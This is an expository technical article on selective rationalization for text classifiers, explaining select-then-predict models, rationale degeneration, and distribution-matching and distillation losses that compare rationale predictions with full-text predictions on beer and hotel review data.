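# Matching full-text and rationale distributions to make extracted explanations faithful

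## How a model can be trained to predict from selected words

A text classifier sorts texts into a few classes, such as positive and negative reviews. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and it is hard to tell from their internal numbers why they put a text in a particular class. Post-hoc methods estimate which words affected a classifier's predictions after it has been trained. Selective rationalization instead builds the explanation into the model. One network picks a few words from the text, and a second network predicts the class from those words alone. The picked words, called the rationale, serve as the explanation. Distribution matching adds a requirement to the training of such models: the rationale must produce nearly the same hidden features and class probabilities as the full text.

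### Selecting, then predicting

The design comes from *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016). A short beer review, used as an example in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019), shows how it works. The second half of the review reads: "looks pretty gross, actually, like swamp water. no head, no lacing." (Lacing is the foam that clings to the glass.) The label for the beer's appearance is negative. The quoted text has sixteen tokens, including punctuation marks.

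The selector, often called the generator, reads the whole text and gives each token a probability of being kept. In the 2016 version it is a recurrent network that runs over the text in both directions, so the probability for "lacing" depends on all the words before and after it. A random draw from these probabilities gives the mask, a string of ones and zeros. A mask that keeps "pretty gross" and "no lacing" has ones at positions 2, 3, 14 and 15. The model multiplies each token's embedding, the vector of numbers that represents it, by the token's mask value. This leaves the kept tokens unchanged and turns the others into zeros. The predictor then makes its prediction from the masked sequence.

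Nobody tells the selector which words are the right ones. Both networks learn from the label $y$ and from two penalties on the mask $z$:

$$\min_{\text{selector},\,\text{predictor}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\,\ell\big(\text{pred}(z \odot e(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|\,\Big]$$

$e(x)$ stands for the embeddings of the text, $\odot$ for multiplication token by token, and the expectation runs over masks drawn from the selector. The first term is the prediction error. Lei and colleagues predicted ratings and used squared error. For class labels, the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to the correct class. The second term counts the kept tokens. Without it, the selector could keep the whole text. The third term counts the switches between kept and dropped tokens, which favours phrases over scattered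 words. The mask above keeps four tokens and switches four times, while a mask that keeps "gross", "swamp", "head" and "lacing" switches eight times. Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$ in their beer experiments, which would make the total penalty $12\lambda_1$ for the first mask and $20\lambda_1$ for the second.

A yes-or-no choice has no slope, so ordinary gradient descent cannot adjust the selector through it. The Gumbel-softmax method gets round this by adding random noise to each token's keep and drop scores and turning them into soft values between 0 and 1, with a temperature setting that controls how close to 0 or 1 they come. The straight-through method rounds those values to a hard mask on the way forward and, on the way back, computes the gradient as though the rounding had not happened. (Lei and colleagues had instead sampled masks and weighted each one by its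 cost, which works but is less stable.)

Ten years later, recent papers still use most of this design. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) uses the pretrained language model BERT for both networks and combines straight-through with Gumbel-softmax, lowering the temperature from 5 to 0.1 during training. It has no continuity penalty, and its length penalty is the squared difference between the number of tokens kept and a target, which is 10% of the text in most of its runs on movie reviews. A target makes the length easier to control than a fixed penalty per word. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) keeps both penalties, also with a target length, and runs the design with small recurrent networks as well as with BERT.

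Other recent work changes the training more. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, train one network to classify the full text and score its words in the same pass. They never train the classification on masked text. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, argue that the label loss is a poor guide for the selector because it has diminishing returns. In the beer review, "pretty gross" alone may be enough to determine the class, in which case adding "no lacing" hardly lowers the loss, even though a person would count it as part of the reason.

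### What the selected words explain

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a separate text generator that has learned from human-written explanations. Such a generator could write that the beer looks like swamp water whether or not the classifier used those words. An explanation can also be faithful but not plausible. If a classifier decides by punctuation, an explanation that displays the punctuation mark is accurate, but no reader would accept it as a reason for calling a beer ugly.

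Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other. For select-then-predict models, the claim rests on a property that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call certification of exclusion in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. A word outside the rationale contributes nothing to the predictor's output, because the mask multiplies it by zero. If the mask stays fixed and "swamp water" becomes "spring water", the predictor receives the same numbers and returns the same probabilities. Attention weights, a common alternative, don't guarantee this, since a word with a low weight can still change the result.

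Once the mask is given, the predictor is guaranteed to use only the selected words, but the mask comes from a network that takes the full text as input. Changing "swamp" to "spring" might well change which words the selector keeps, and the rationale would not show why. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe the extreme form as a dominant selector. The selector in effect determines the class from one span, say "swamp water", and passes on another, say "no lacing", that will lead the predictor to the same class. The rationale then looks reasonable and is the predictor's only input, but it omits the words that determined the class.

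The guarantee also doesn't cover the positions of the masked words. In Dai and Goebel's implementation, the zeros stay in place and the network adds position information after the masking. The predictor therefore has access to the positions of the gaps, though not to the words that were there, and a selector could encode the class in the pattern of gaps.

### Degeneration

Yu, Chang and colleagues coined the term degeneration for a failure in which the rationale signals the class through trivial tokens. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, explain it using the example of a hyphen. Early in training the selector is close to random, and it may happen to keep "-" somewhat more often in negative reviews. The predictor learns this association. The selector then lowers the loss by keeping "-" in every negative review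 and in no positive one, and the predictor only needs to check whether a hyphen is there. The loss is very low because the prediction is right, the rationale is one token long, and there are at most two switches between selected and unselected tokens. In a real example from the paper, the reviewer complains of stale cereal grains in the aroma, and the model kept only "-" and correctly predicted negative.

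Similarly, one model in the experiments of Yu, Chang and colleagues reduced the whole swamp-water review to a full stop, "looks", "no" and "no". That model's selector also received a predicted label.

The trick works only if the selector has already worked out the class from the full text, because the hyphen just passes the result to the predictor. A predictor can also easily learn to rely on such tokens, as a test by Liu, Niu and colleagues on beer aroma reviews shows. They trained a selector on the sparsity and continuity penalties alone, so that it kept a random 10% of each review, and then trained a predictor on the selected words. Its training accuracy reached about 95%. To check whether the random words still carried sentiment, they gave the same selections to a classifier trained on full reviews, which reached only about 58%. Most of the 95% therefore came from accidental patterns,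 and the predictor did poorly on the validation reviews. I think this shows how easily the first step towards degeneration can happen, but not how often real models complete it.

Once the selector and predictor have converged on a poor selection, training tends to keep them there. Yu, Zhang and colleagues call this interlocking and illustrate it with a two-sentence text whose first sentence is more informative. The loss is 1 if both networks specialise in the first sentence and 2 if both specialise in the second. But if both specialise in the second, switching only the selector raises the loss to 10, and switching only the predictor raises it to 20. They also proved that the loss, with the predictor fully adapted to each selection policy, is concave in that policy. Its minima are therefore at the corners, and a corner can be a policy of always picking the worse sentence.

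Distribution matching is one proposed remedy. Lei and colleagues had described a rationale as words that suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text, but their loss compares the rationale's prediction with the label, not with the full text's prediction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) add a comparison with the full text in *Distribution Matching for Rationalization*. They argue that if a classifier uses "great movie" in "this is a great movie", both should give it similar hidden features and similar class probabilities. Their method, DMR, adds one loss to match the probabilities, with a classifier trained on full texts as the teacher, and another to match the statistics of the features. These losses are meant to make the predictor less likely to rely on hyphens, although a selector that encodes the class in its choice of words might still satisfy both.

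### The beer and hotel reviews

Most of the evidence in this field comes from two collections. BeerAdvocate holds about 1.5 million beer reviews, on average 145 words long, with separate star ratings for aspects such as appearance, aroma and palate (the feel in the mouth). HotelReview, which researchers in this field usually take from Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, covers location, service and cleanliness. Experimenters usually turn the ratings into positive and negative labels and train a separate model for each aspect. The training reviews carry labels only. For a small test set, annotators also marked the words or sentences that bear on the aspect. Liu, Niu and colleagues give these figures for the versions they used:

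| Aspect | Training reviews | Annotated test reviews (positive / negative) | Share of text marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 33,782 | 923 / 13 | 18.5% |
| Beer: aroma | 30,338 | 848 / 29 | 15.6% |
| Beer: palate | 27,304 | 785 / 20 | 12.4% |
| Hotel: location | 14,472 | 104 / 96 | 8.5% |
| Hotel: service | 101,484 | 101 / 99 | 11.5% |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 150,098 | 99 / 101 | 8.9% |

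Three scores compare a model's rationale with the words annotators marked. Precision is the share of selected tokens that annotators marked, recall is the share of marked tokens that the model selected, and F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. Suppose an annotator marked "pretty gross" and "no head, no lacing" in the beer review, which is seven tokens counting the comma. The rationale "pretty gross", "no lacing" has a precision of 4/4, a recall of 4/7 and an F1 of about 73%.

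These scores measure agreement with people, which is plausibility, and do not directly measure faithfulness. They also depend heavily on how much text the model may keep. A model that selects 10% of the text when annotators marked 18.5% cannot have a recall much above one half. For beer appearance, Liu, Niu and colleagues report an F1 of 48.8 for the basic design at about 10% of the text and 72.1 at about 20%. The annotations can also miss relevant text. *You Only Forward Once* (2023) gives a hotel review in which the annotators marked "good location" but left out a phrase about what the hotel was close to, which arguably supports the same judgement. The beer test sets also contain hardly any negative reviews (13 out of 936 for appearance), so a model that chose sensible words for positive reviews and only a hyphen for every negative one would lose almost nothing in F1 there.

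A stronger network does not guarantee better agreement either. *FR* (2022) describes a variant in which the selector and predictor share one encoder, the part of the network that turns words into features. Liu, Niu and colleagues report that, when this variant selects about 10% of the text, its F1 for beer appearance is 50.8 with small recurrent networks and 26.4 with BERT.

The beer data also come in two versions that differ greatly in difficulty. In the raw reviews, the ratings of different aspects have an average correlation of 63.5%, so a model can predict the rating for appearance from remarks about smell. Lei and colleagues therefore built a decorrelated subset for each aspect. They used linear regression to predict each aspect's rating from the other ratings and kept the reviews with the largest prediction errors, about 80,000 to 90,000 per aspect. On decorrelated data, the basic design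 reaches the F1 of 72.1 just mentioned. Huang and colleagues quote an F1 of 12.3 for the same design and aspect, with 15.8% of the text selected, from earlier work by Chang and colleagues that left the correlations in. The two experiments also differ in other details, so the correlations may not explain the whole gap, but F1 scores from the two versions are not comparable.

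## Choosing the full-text prediction that the rationale should match

A select-then-predict model makes no full-text prediction of its own, so anyone who adds a matching loss has to get one from elsewhere, and there are at least five possible sources.

Suppose the predictor receives "pretty gross" and "no lacing" from the swamp-water review and gives the negative class a probability of 97%. The reviewer's label is negative, which counts as 100%. Among all reviews worded like this one, perhaps 90% are negative. A teacher trained on full reviews outputs 97%, while the predictor itself outputs 80% on the whole review. A classifier already in use on a beer website might output 55%. The prediction from the rationale then equals the teacher's and differs from the other four values.

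| Target | Example | What must be trained | What a perfect match shows | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 100% | Selector and predictor | The predictor gets the class right from the rationale | The dataset, as this selector samples it |
| True distribution of the label given the text | 90% | Selector, plus a network that estimates the distribution for any subset of words | The remaining words add no information about the label | The dataset |
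| Separate full-text teacher | 97% | Teacher first, then selector and predictor | The predictor can reproduce the teacher's output from the rationale | The teacher's outputs, but not which words it used |
| Same predictor on the full text | 80% | Selector and predictor, with the predictor trained on full and masked text | Restoring the other words would not change the predictor's output | The predictor |
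| Finished model already in use | 55% | Selector, and in some methods a substitute predictor | The finished model, or its substitute, gives the same output without the other words | The finished model, or its substitute |

### Explaining the dataset

The original loss of Lei and colleagues uses the label. Liu and colleagues call this kind of training "data-centric", meaning that it explains the connection between a text and its label rather than the output of a specific model. This is sensible for finding out which remarks go with low ratings, but of little help in finding out why the website's classifier gave 55%.

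Matching the label can fail even when the goal is to explain the data. A predictor trained with cross-entropy learns the probability of each label given the rationale, but only from rationales produced by one particular selector $g$. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, it learns $P(Y \mid Z, g)$, where $Z$ is the rationale, but people interpret this as $P(Y \mid Z)$. Degeneration makes the two diverge. If hyphens are equally common in both classes, $P(Y \mid Z) = P(Y)$ for the hyphen rationale, while $P(Y \mid Z, g)$ is close to 0 or 1.

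The true distribution avoids this, at least on paper. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, define the goal as the smallest set of features $S$ for which

$$F(y \mid x_S) = F(y \mid x)$$

$x_S$ is the selected part of the input $x$, and $F$ can be the distribution that the data came from or a trained model. The true $F$ for beer reviews is unknown, so it has to be estimated. REAL-X, which trains a selector, and EVAL-X, which checks the rationales of other methods, both use a network trained to predict the label from randomly masked inputs, where each feature is kept with probability one half. Because the masks are independent of the input, they can't carry the class.

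With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the estimate is exact for every subset. But for a review of 145 words, such masks nearly always keep between 55 and 90 words. The network would be trained on almost no subsets as short as a 15-word rationale, so its estimate for one would be an extrapolation.

A perfect match with the true distribution also gives no information about any particular classifier. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show how much an explanation of the data can differ from an explanation of the model. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, then computed Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction among the features. When they averaged the model's output over people who share the known feature values, body mass index received credit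 because it is correlated with the model's inputs, even though the model had never received it. Body mass index received no credit when they used a version of Shapley values that breaks those correlations.

They argue that the right version depends on the purpose. An applicant who was refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model responds to. In their loan experiment, changing the features ranked highest by the version that breaks correlations lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than changing those ranked highest by the averaging version. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response needs to learn about the data. In a simulation with 40 causal genes among 1,000, the averaging version found more of them. The raw beer reviews raise the same problem because their ratings are correlated. "Stale grains" helps to predict a low appearance rating even if a given classifier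 ignores every remark about smell.

The difference between explaining the model and explaining the data shrinks as classifiers improve. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) proves, for the averaging kind of Shapley value, that the two converge as the model's probabilities approach the true ones. This may be why papers on rationales often switch between them without comment. But people often want an explanation because they suspect that the classifier has learned something wrong, and if it has, the two differ.

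### The argument for matching

Huang and colleagues ask for similar features and outputs "when the same classifier is applied" to the rationale and the full text. They define the rationale as the text that the classifier actually uses for its prediction. Their argument also needs the unstated premise that unused text has no effect on the classifier's computation. If both hold, removing the unused text does not change the features or class probabilities.

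The paper's example, "this is a great movie", fits the premise well, but "this is not a great movie" is harder. If the rationale is "great movie", the prediction probably flips. One could reply that the classifier also uses "not", so "not" belongs in the rationale. This saves the premise by counting a word as used whenever removing it changes the computation. But in a neural network that processes the whole sentence, removing even "this" shifts the hidden features a little, so the rationale would be nearly the whole text. If "used" means only the words that matter most, the premise is false, though it may be close enough to true for a loss that rewards similarity.

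A word like "not" can also affect the prediction only through the selector. In "not a great movie, just a dull one", the presence of "not" may lead the selector to keep "dull" and drop "great", and the rationale then leaves out "not" itself. Jethani and colleagues proved more generally that when a selector and predictor are trained together under a length penalty, the best solution leaves out features that only determine which other features matter. Their medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. When troponin is abnormal, heart imaging is the informative test, and when it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. Such a model would show the imaging result and leave out the troponin.

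Masking causes a separate problem, because a classifier trained on full texts was never trained on input with zeros in place of words. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give a simple example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Someone trains BERT to classify single words by sentiment, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with BERT's mask token. The token never appeared in training for this task, so the output for it depends largely on the random starting weights and other settings.

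They also measured the effect by removing the same randomly chosen tokens from movie-review sentences in several ways. With BERT, filling the gaps with zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than filling them with mask tokens. Since the missing words were the same, the difference came from the filler. So when a classifier's output changes after masking, part of the change may be unrelated to whether it used the missing words.

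Their remedy is to add a randomly masked copy of every text to the training data, keeping between 5% and 50% of the tokens. This raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on normal text by 0.7 points on average. It works for a predictor that is still in training, but not for explaining a finished model, because retraining would produce a different model and the explanation would be about that one.

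The predictor in a select-then-predict model learns only from rationales, so the full text is unfamiliar to it. Comparing its outputs on the full text and the rationale is informative only if its training includes both kinds of input.

Even if the premises hold, they show only that if the classifier uses only the words in the rationale, its outputs on the full text and the rationale will agree. Training makes the outputs agree, and the reader is then supposed to conclude that the classifier used these words, which doesn't follow. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, describe a network that counts digits to decide whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s, and gives the same answer when it receives only a single 8.

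### Teacher and predictor in DMR

Huang and colleagues' argument assumes that one classifier is applied to both the full text and the rationale. Their feature loss fits this argument because it compares the predictor's features for the two inputs. Their output loss does not, because its target comes from the teacher, a separate network that they train beforehand. The teacher has 100 hidden units and the predictor has 102, with the extra two for the class label.

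A perfect output match is therefore weaker evidence about either network than the argument implies. The teacher may have relied on "swamp water" while the predictor relies on "no lacing", and both may output 97%. Testing whether the selected words are enough for the teacher would require running the teacher on the rationale, and no term in the loss does this. The loss includes the predictor's full-text features but not its full-text probabilities, so nothing directly trains the predictor to classify a whole review.

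The teacher is independent of the selector because it learned from full reviews before the selector existed, so it can't have picked up a private code with it, such as the hyphen. Its probabilities are therefore an outside reference, and they give a predictor that has to reproduce them more information than a label alone would. This is a good reason to expect better training, but it gives weaker support for calling the result an explanation of the teacher.

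The teacher can also affect which words the model selects. DMR builds on an earlier design in which the selector receives a class label along with the text. Huang and colleagues supplied the true label when comparing DMR with that design, but they note that the teacher's predicted label can replace it. The rationale then depends partly on a full-text prediction by a network other than the predictor.

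In Dai and Goebel's method, the teacher also extracts rationales, and the student learns from the teacher's selections and predictions. A perfect match between the two models shows that the student behaves like another select-then-predict model and involves no full-text prediction.

Using the same predictor on both sides comes closest to the original argument. The usual measure is sufficiency, which Hase and colleagues write as

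$$\text{Suff} = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x_S)_{\hat y}$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $\hat y$ is the class it predicts from the full text, and $x_S$ is the text with everything outside the rationale masked. In the example, the predictor gives 80% on the full review and 97% on the rationale, so the score is −17 points. Lower scores count as better, so this would look like an excellent rationale, although the two outputs clearly do not match. A matching loss penalises the difference in both directions.

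Sufficiency describes one model's confidence, and it doesn't easily support other claims. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) measures the sufficiency of human-marked rationales and tests whether a good score predicts that adding the rationale information will improve classification, but the results did not support this.

Jacovi and Goldberg, as *This Reads Like That* (2023) summarises them, suggest letting the model classify the full text first and then building up a rationale until it leads to the same class. The rationale then at least matches the prediction that people act on. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, prefer the rationale to come before the prediction, but they argue that the selector then needs explaining too. They replaced single words in movie-review sentences with words of similar meaning. Among the cases where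 the predicted class stayed the same, the rationale changed in 33.5% for one model and 22.6% for another, and none of the five targets explains why.

### Explaining a finished model

The last target belongs to a somewhat different line of work, which starts with a trained model and leaves it alone. L2X, from Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, needs only the finished model's class probabilities $P_m(y \mid x)$ for full texts and no labels. One new network scores the words and selects $k$ of them. A second new network receives these words, with zeros elsewhere, and learns to reproduce the finished model's probabilities. For a given text, the ideal selection is the set $S$ of $k$ words that minimises

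$$-\sum_y P_m(y \mid x)\,\log P_m(y \mid x_S)$$

$P_m(y \mid x_S)$ is the finished model's average output over all texts that contain the selected words. L2X avoids the problem of unfamiliar input because it never runs the finished model on masked text. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue that this kind of averaging is the only way to remove features that is consistent with the axioms of probability. The drawback, as in the body mass index example, is that a word the finished model ignores can still be selected if it tends to occur with words the model uses. The second network can also learn to use the selection itself as a signal. Jethani and colleagues, for example, got 96% accuracy on handwritten digits from L2X with one selected pixel per image.

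DiffMask, the method of De Cao and colleagues, uses the finished model as its only predictor. Small classifiers use the model's hidden states to select which words to mask, and the model then runs again on the masked text. Training keeps as few words as possible while holding the divergence between the model's outputs on the full and masked texts below a set margin. The method replaces masked words with a vector $b$, which it learns along with the masks, because there is no reason to assume that a zero vector is neutral. A perfect match means that the finished model's output stays the same when $b$ replaces the dropped words.

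That alone would still allow a single 8 to explain the counting network. DiffMask tries to prevent this by basing each decision on hidden states up to a given layer, so that it drops a word only if those states already show that the word isn't needed. On the counting task, where the correct attribution over hidden states is known, DiffMask's attributions diverged from it by 0.00 on average, against 0.27 for an exact search for the smallest sufficient input. DiffMask almost always left more than 90% of a question-answering model's predictions unchanged, even when it masked more than 95% of the tokens. The share of unchanged predictions is the right quantity to report for a finished model, because it compares the model's predictions on the masked text with its own predictions on the full text.

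Recent work follows both routes. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) optimises a mask for an existing model and aims for rationales that also resemble those marked by people. Hou, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TEFM*, explain a fine-tuned language model that predicts from hospital records whether a patient died. The input features are diagnoses, drugs and similar entries, which an encoder compresses into a few codes for the language model. Because they can't pass gradients through the language model, they train a small classifier to imitate it. Their output loss compares the classifier's predictions from the full and masked records. A second loss compares the encoder's features for the two records.

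The full-text prediction and the rationale prediction thus both come from the imitator, so the result applies to the language model only to the extent that the imitator matches it. Hase and colleagues raise a similar objection to EVAL-X, whose scores may not reflect the model that performs the task.

Hou and colleagues run the language model on the selected features, but they report its accuracy against the true outcome, which was 82.1% with the full record and 80.4% with 20% of the features (72.9% without the encoder loss). For a yes-or-no prediction, accuracies of 82.1% and 80.4% are compatible with the model giving the same answer in anywhere from 62.5% to 98.3% of cases, depending on how many patients it gets wrong both times.

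## Matching class probabilities through a teacher

DMR takes its target from a separate full-text teacher and trains in two stages. First the teacher learns to classify whole reviews from their labels, like any other classifier. After that it stays fixed, so a single pass over the training reviews yields every target probability, and the program can store them. In the second stage the selector and predictor train together, and a loss compares the predictor's class probabilities with the teacher's for the same review. Huang and colleagues define this output loss as

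$$l_{\text{om}} = -\sum_y p_t(y)\,\log p(y)$$

where $p_t$ is the teacher's output for the full review and $p$ is the predictor's output for the rationale. This is the usual cross-entropy, with the teacher's probabilities in place of the label. It has two parts:

$$l_{\text{om}} = \underbrace{-\sum_y p_t(y)\log p_t(y)}_{\text{entropy of the teacher}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p_t(y)\log\frac{p_t(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{KL divergence from teacher to predictor}}$$

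The entropy measures how uncertain the teacher is, and the predictor can't change it, so training can reduce only the divergence. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a study of language models, drops the entropy term during training for this reason. With the entropy included, a loss of 0.5 can mean a perfect match with an uncertain teacher or a poor match with a confident one, so monitoring the match requires subtracting the entropy first.

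Suppose the teacher gives a review 80% negative and 20% positive, and the label is negative.

| Predictor's output (negative, positive) | Output loss | Divergence alone | Label loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.545 | 0.044 | 0.105 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.223 |

The output loss is lower at 0.8, but the label loss is lower at 0.9. DMR trains the predictor on both, with a weight $\lambda_4$ on the output loss. Ignoring the feature loss, the best output for this review is a weighted average of the label, 1, and the teacher's output, 0.8. This average is $(1 + 0.8\lambda_4)/(1+\lambda_4)$, which is 0.9 for $\lambda_4 = 1$ and 0.84 for $\lambda_4 = 4$.

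### What soft targets add

Huang and colleagues justify the output loss by arguing that a label alone gives too little training signal. The idea comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They trained small "student" networks on the class probabilities of larger ones, a method they called distillation. These probabilities, or soft targets, indicate which wrong answers are more plausible than others. For example, a picture of a BMW has a small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, and a much smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot.

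On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when trained on labels alone and 74 when also trained to match the outputs of a large network, which made 67. In speech recognition, a model trained on only 3% of the data reached 44.5% accuracy with labels and 57.0% with soft targets. The same model reached 58.9% when trained on all the data with labels.

Beer reviews have only two classes, so the teacher's probabilities can't rank the wrong answers, but they do show how clear each case is. The teacher might give the negative class 97% for the swamp-water review and 60% for one that criticises a thin head but praises the colour, though both are labelled negative.

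This makes the simplest form of degeneration a little harder. If the selector keeps a hyphen in every negative review, the label loss can fall to zero, but the predictor has only one output for a hyphen. If the teacher gives half of those reviews 97% and half 60%, the predictor's best output is 78.5%, which leaves an average divergence of 0.117. A selector could still avoid this divergence by using a hyphen for clear cases and a comma for doubtful ones. DMR also applies the output loss only to the predictor, so the remaining divergence does not directly discourage the selector from keeping hyphens.

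Some of the benefit of soft targets may not come from the teacher. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, replaced the teacher's output with equal probabilities for all classes. This uniform target contains no information about the input, but it still discourages extreme confidence. On spoken words, the best accuracy was 89.2% with the uniform target, 88.7% with a real teacher and 87.0% with neither. But on ImageNet, a small image classifier reached 70.3% with a real teacher and 68.4% with the uniform target. Huang and colleagues compare training with and without the output loss but do not try a uniform target, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of the teacher's information from the effect of softer targets in general.

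### Temperature

*Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) points out that a confident teacher's soft targets start to look like labels, which removes the reason for using a teacher. DMR may be prone to this, because its teacher supplies targets for the same reviews the teacher was trained on. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained an image teacher that classified 99.98% of its training images correctly. Distillation from it barely changed how often the student's test predictions differed from the teacher's (15.1% of images, against 15.3% without distillation). With a teacher that had learned from randomly altered images and classified 84% of them correctly, distillation reduced the share from 19.6% to 13.6%.

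Hinton and colleagues soften the targets with a temperature $T$. A classifier computes a score $z_y$ for each class, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y) = \frac{\exp(z_y/T)}{\sum_{k}\exp(z_k/T)}$$

A temperature of $T = 1$ gives the ordinary output and is the only setting DMR uses. With two classes, a temperature of $T$ takes the $T$-th root of the odds. If the teacher gives one class a probability of 97%, the odds are about 32 to 1, and $T = 5$ reduces them to about 2 to 1, or 67%. Temperatures below 1 make the prediction more confident, so $T = 0.1$ turns a probability of 80% into odds of more than a million to one. The student uses the same temperature as the teacher during training and returns to $T = 1$ afterwards.

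Raising the temperature also changes which differences the loss penalizes most. At very high temperatures, the loss approaches the squared difference between the logits. The gap between 97% and 99.7% then adds almost three times as much to the loss as the gap between 50% and 80%, whereas at $T=1$ it adds about a fifth as much. Because the gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$, Hinton and colleagues multiply the loss by $T^2$ when they combine it with a label loss.

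The best temperature depends on the networks. The digit result above used a temperature of 20, but for a student with only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 1 to 4 lowered a small text model's best accuracy from 57.5% to 57.0% and made the model less similar to its teacher.

### Copying the teacher's mistakes

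The student is trained toward the teacher's probabilities whether or not they are right. If the teacher gives 80% to negative and the label is positive, the weighted average from before puts the predictor at 40% negative when $\lambda_4 = 1$, so it still predicts the label. It would predict the teacher's class only with $\lambda_4$ above 1.67. If the teacher gives 97% to negative, that threshold falls to about 1.06, so confident errors are easier to copy.

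Mason-Williams and colleagues show that a student can copy a specific error from its teacher. They trained a small language model on text in which every "the" was changed to "tha", then used it to teach students that learned from unaltered text. On test prompts ending in "th", the teacher completed the word as "tha" 454 times. Students without the teacher did so about 106 times on average, and students that relied mostly on the teacher did so 436 times. In their other experiments, when distillation made a student clearly more similar to its teacher, agreement on the teacher's wrong answers tended to rise more than agreement on its right ones. In one text model, the largest increases were 10 percentage points for wrong answers and about 2 for right ones.

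These are rates within each group, though, and two good models already agree on most of the texts the teacher gets right, so agreement there has less room to increase. For a teacher with 90% accuracy, 10 more points of agreement on its errors would affect 1% of all texts, while 2 more points on its correct answers would affect 1.8%. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), which classifies the particle sprays from high-energy collisions, reports that students inherit their own teacher's mistakes but that distillation removes many more mistakes than it adds.

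Student models also copy their teacher's confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained versions of one language model on different confidence targets, and each version's confidence followed its own target. The version trained on the original model's stated confidence remained overconfident where the original had been.

Whether any of this is a defect depends on the purpose. A rationale model meant to explain the teacher should reproduce the teacher's errors. DMR's label loss discourages this, whereas L2X has no such loss.

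### Which divergence to use

By using cross-entropy, DMR commits itself to the KL divergence from teacher to predictor, usually called forward KL. So does *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023), another rationale method, which minimises the divergence from the full-text prediction to the rationale prediction. Reverse KL exchanges the two distributions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of them with their average $m$:

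$$\text{JS} = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m)$$

The differences show up when one side is much more confident than the other, or when the two disagree about the class.

| Teacher, negative | Predictor, negative | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 0.429 | 0.181 | 0.058 |
| 99% | 80% | 0.181 | 0.429 | 0.058 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 5.03 | 1.60 | 0.42 |

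Forward KL gives a larger penalty than reverse KL when the predictor assigns almost no probability to a class that has non-negligible probability under the teacher, while reverse KL gives the larger penalty when the roles are swapped. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) describes the two penalties similarly. Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric in the two distributions and never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69.

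In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) prove that the two directions of KL give nearly the same gradient when student and teacher are close, so the choice of direction matters only when they differ substantially. In ordinary distillation, both networks receive the same input and a capable student can come close to the teacher. A predictor that receives only a rationale often can't, however capable it is, because different reviews can lead to the same rationale.

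If the selector reduces two reviews to the same words, "pretty gross", the predictor has to give both the same output. Suppose the teacher gives one review a 99% probability of being negative and the other, which goes on to praise the colour, 50%. The best output under forward KL is the arithmetic mean of the teacher's probabilities, 74.5%. Under reverse KL it is the geometric mean, rescaled so that the class probabilities add up to one, which gives 90.9%. (Hinton and colleagues mention the same two means in connection with combining several models.) With forward KL, the predictor's average entropy is 0.568 and the teacher's is 0.375. The difference, 0.193, equals the remaining divergence. Zucchet and Linderman prove that this equality holds in general for forward KL at the end of training. Reverse KL gives the predictor an entropy of 0.306, lower than the teacher's. They find that reverse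 KL usually lowers entropy, though not when the teacher is too hard to imitate.

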